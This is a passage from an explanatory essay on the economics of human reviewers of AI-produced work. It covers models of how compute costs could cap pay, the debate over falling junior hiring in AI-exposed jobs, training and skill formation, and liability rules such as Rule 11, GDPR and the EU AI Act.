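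In this model, machines eventually do all the work that limits growth, though people may still do some of it alongside them. If review limited growth, each review would become more valuable as drafts piled up, until it was worth using computing power to do it. If review were supplementary, people might remain the only ones doing it. In both cases, the cost of the computing needed to replace a reviewer would cap that reviewer's pay. If an AI system could do an hour of review for $30, a firm would have no reason to pay a person $50 for the same work.

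This is nearly the opposite of what Catalini and colleagues expect, because they doubt that more computing can produce trustworthy checks. But both could be right at different times. Restrepo finds that if progress depends on better algorithms, people whose tasks machines can't yet do may earn a large premium, which disappears when machines learn the last of those tasks. Reviewers' pay could therefore rise for years and then drop suddenly, so a rise today would be weak evidence about their pay in the long run.

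Labour's share of income falls towards zero in this model, but total wages don't fall below their level before the new AI. If they did, people could do better by setting up a separate economy without the AI. That argument is weaker if both economies need the same scarce land or energy. It also applies only to total wages, so some workers could still earn less than before.

The end point may also be a long way off. Restrepo puts the economy's current computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. By those figures, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all computers. Labour's share could fall much sooner if AI needs far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job.

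The ceiling on pay disappears if some essential task can't be automated at any price. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labour then remains necessary however much computing power is available. The paper focuses on physical work, but a law that requires a person's approval could have a similar effect.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

Senior reviewers usually start as juniors, so if firms hire fewer juniors, they could eventually run short of senior reviewers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analyses payroll records for several million US workers. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations where AI could do the largest share of the work, and rose by about 10% in the rest.

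Employment of young workers in AI-exposed jobs is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed jobs. Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than losing more of those they had. The falls are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to replace tasks. Base pay has not adjusted in the same way, and there is no sign of widespread job losses.

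Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these facts without claiming that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they account for each occupation's education requirements. It is also smaller in national surveys, and in some cases the occupations had diverged before ChatGPT was released.

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, which sells AI, blame interest rates instead. *Looking for the Ladder*, their response to an earlier version of the study, points out that job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Postings for junior and senior roles then fell roughly in parallel.

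They also argue that using a narrow age band exaggerates the damage to young people. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds join. Older groups stay about the same size, because younger workers age into them.

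Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates are not a good explanation for why entry-level hiring fell more than other hiring. In their August update, they add that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they control for each occupation's exposure to interest rates.

The two explanations may fit different years. For software engineers and customer service staff, almost half of the fall that the earlier study measured had happened by June 2023, when few firms could have replaced juniors with AI. Interest rates are a weaker explanation for 2025 and 2026. But the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so only about four of the 19 points have appeared since agents became common. Even if AI caused all of that increase, the data don't yet show a large effect from agents in particular.

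Evidence from Denmark also suggests caution. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite a 2025 study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found AI had almost no effect on pay or hours. Employment of early-career workers fell in Denmark too, but AI wasn't the cause.

Students seem to have noticed the weak hiring, whatever its cause. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026). Over two years, enrolment in the field fell by 18% among undergraduates and 27% among graduate students.

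These figures reflect students' expectations, which may be wrong. Many graduate students in the field come from abroad, so visa rules could also explain some of the fall. But fewer students now will probably mean fewer experienced reviewers in the 2030s, even if demand for them recovers.

### Where the next reviewers come from

People learn to judge work partly by doing it, and agents now do much of what beginners used to practise on. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. In their simplest version, experience settles at

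(time on routine work + time on practice) / rate of forgetting

If people spend half their time on routine work, do no separate practice and lose 10% of their experience a year, their experience settles at 0.5/0.1 = 5. If agents take over half of the routine work, it falls to 2.5, which doubles the cost of verifying. People could restore it to 5 by using the time saved to practise, as long as practice teaches them as much as real work does.

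Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that firms don't like to pay for this kind of general training, because a rival can hire the employee afterwards. Juniors have traditionally covered the cost of their training by doing routine work. A law firm, for instance, might bill $400–600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. If an agent does that work for a few dollars, the firm has much less reason to hire the associate.

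In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) work out when such arrangements survive. The later version of the paper compares the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the trained person's output is more than *e* (about 2.72) times the novice's, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI.

For example, if the novice produces $100,000 a year and the expert $300,000, the ratio is 3 and the career is safe. If AI improves until a novice has to produce $150,000 to beat it, the ratio falls to 2. Training might still be worthwhile, but that is no longer guaranteed. AI can also raise the ratio by making experts more productive. Rayo told Kellogg Insight (2026) that the outcome is "a race between the two".

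Juniors who do get hired may learn less if they leave the thinking to AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library they didn't know. Those who could use an AI assistant weren't significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, a skill reviewers need.

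Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how participants used the assistant. Those who handed over the coding scored poorly, while those who asked it to explain concepts did much better. This comparison is weaker than the main result because keener learners may have asked more questions. The quiz also came straight after one short session, so it doesn't measure how people develop over years.

In a larger trial, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students maths practice, some with an ordinary chatbot and some with an AI tutor that gave hints instead of answers. Students with the ordinary chatbot did better than the control group in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. Those with the tutor did about as well as the control group in the exam. AI help therefore needn't slow learning, but a tool that firms buy to finish work quickly will probably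 resemble the ordinary chatbot.

Firms could also train reviewers without relying on production work. A junior developer could search hundreds of past changes for planted faults and learn immediately which they had missed, which is faster feedback than most developers ever got. Catalini and colleagues are optimistic about this kind of simulated practice, though they think it can bring people only up to the limits of current knowledge.

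It isn't clear how much code a reviewer needs to have written. A firm could test this by training some juniors mainly to write code and others mainly to review it, then comparing how many serious faults each group catches a year later. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) suggests one reason to expect a difference. It treats an expert's most valuable knowledge as tacit, meaning the expert can't fully put it into words and a novice has to learn it by working alongside them. Practice exercises might teach juniors to find known kinds of fault but not what an expert would worry about in a new system.

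### Keeping a person to answer for the work

A firm may keep a human reviewer who catches almost nothing that machines miss, so that a person is accountable for mistakes. Someone harmed by a mistake may want an explanation, an apology or compensation, and nobody can fine an AI agent or take away its licence.

Some laws already require a person to take responsibility for work. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that they have made reasonable inquiries into its contents. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Better AI would not remove this duty, but it could change what counts as a reasonable inquiry.

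The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Nominally involving a person may not be enough to avoid the restriction. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

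The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and lending, to design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU institutions have moved to postpone them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending.

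Liability can improve checking by giving firms a reason to spend more on it. In the earlier example, verifying a contract cost $200 and the firm would pay only $150. If the firm had to compensate clients in full for bad contracts, it might raise its budget to $250, which would again cover the check. This works when the firm that sets the budget also pays for the mistakes.

Holding a person responsible for automated work goes badly when that person had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest person can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it. One of the paper's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Much of the blame fell on the pilots,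 although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in those conditions.

A reviewer who has to approve 200 changes in an eight-hour day has under two and a half minutes for each. If a faulty change gets through, the record will show that a person approved it, but not that the firm left too little time to read it carefully.

It is fair to hold reviewers responsible for faults only if they have enough time and information to find them, and the authority to reject the work without being punished for the delay. A reviewer who has never rejected anything may have received only good work, or may have known that rejecting it wasn't really an option.

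Accepting liability won't necessarily make reviewers rich. Few employees could pay for a $10 million mistake, so the employer or an insurer would carry most of the risk and could keep most of the reward. Catalini and colleagues expect top verifiers to cluster in a few large firms that can afford such losses. Someone hired only to take the blame needs no special skill, so the firm could probably pay them little.

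Licensed professionals are in a stronger position. If the law allows only physicians to approve prescriptions, an AI system can't take over that task, even if it is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes. The rule could keep physicians' pay high, but the number employed would depend on how many prescriptions each one may approve in a day.
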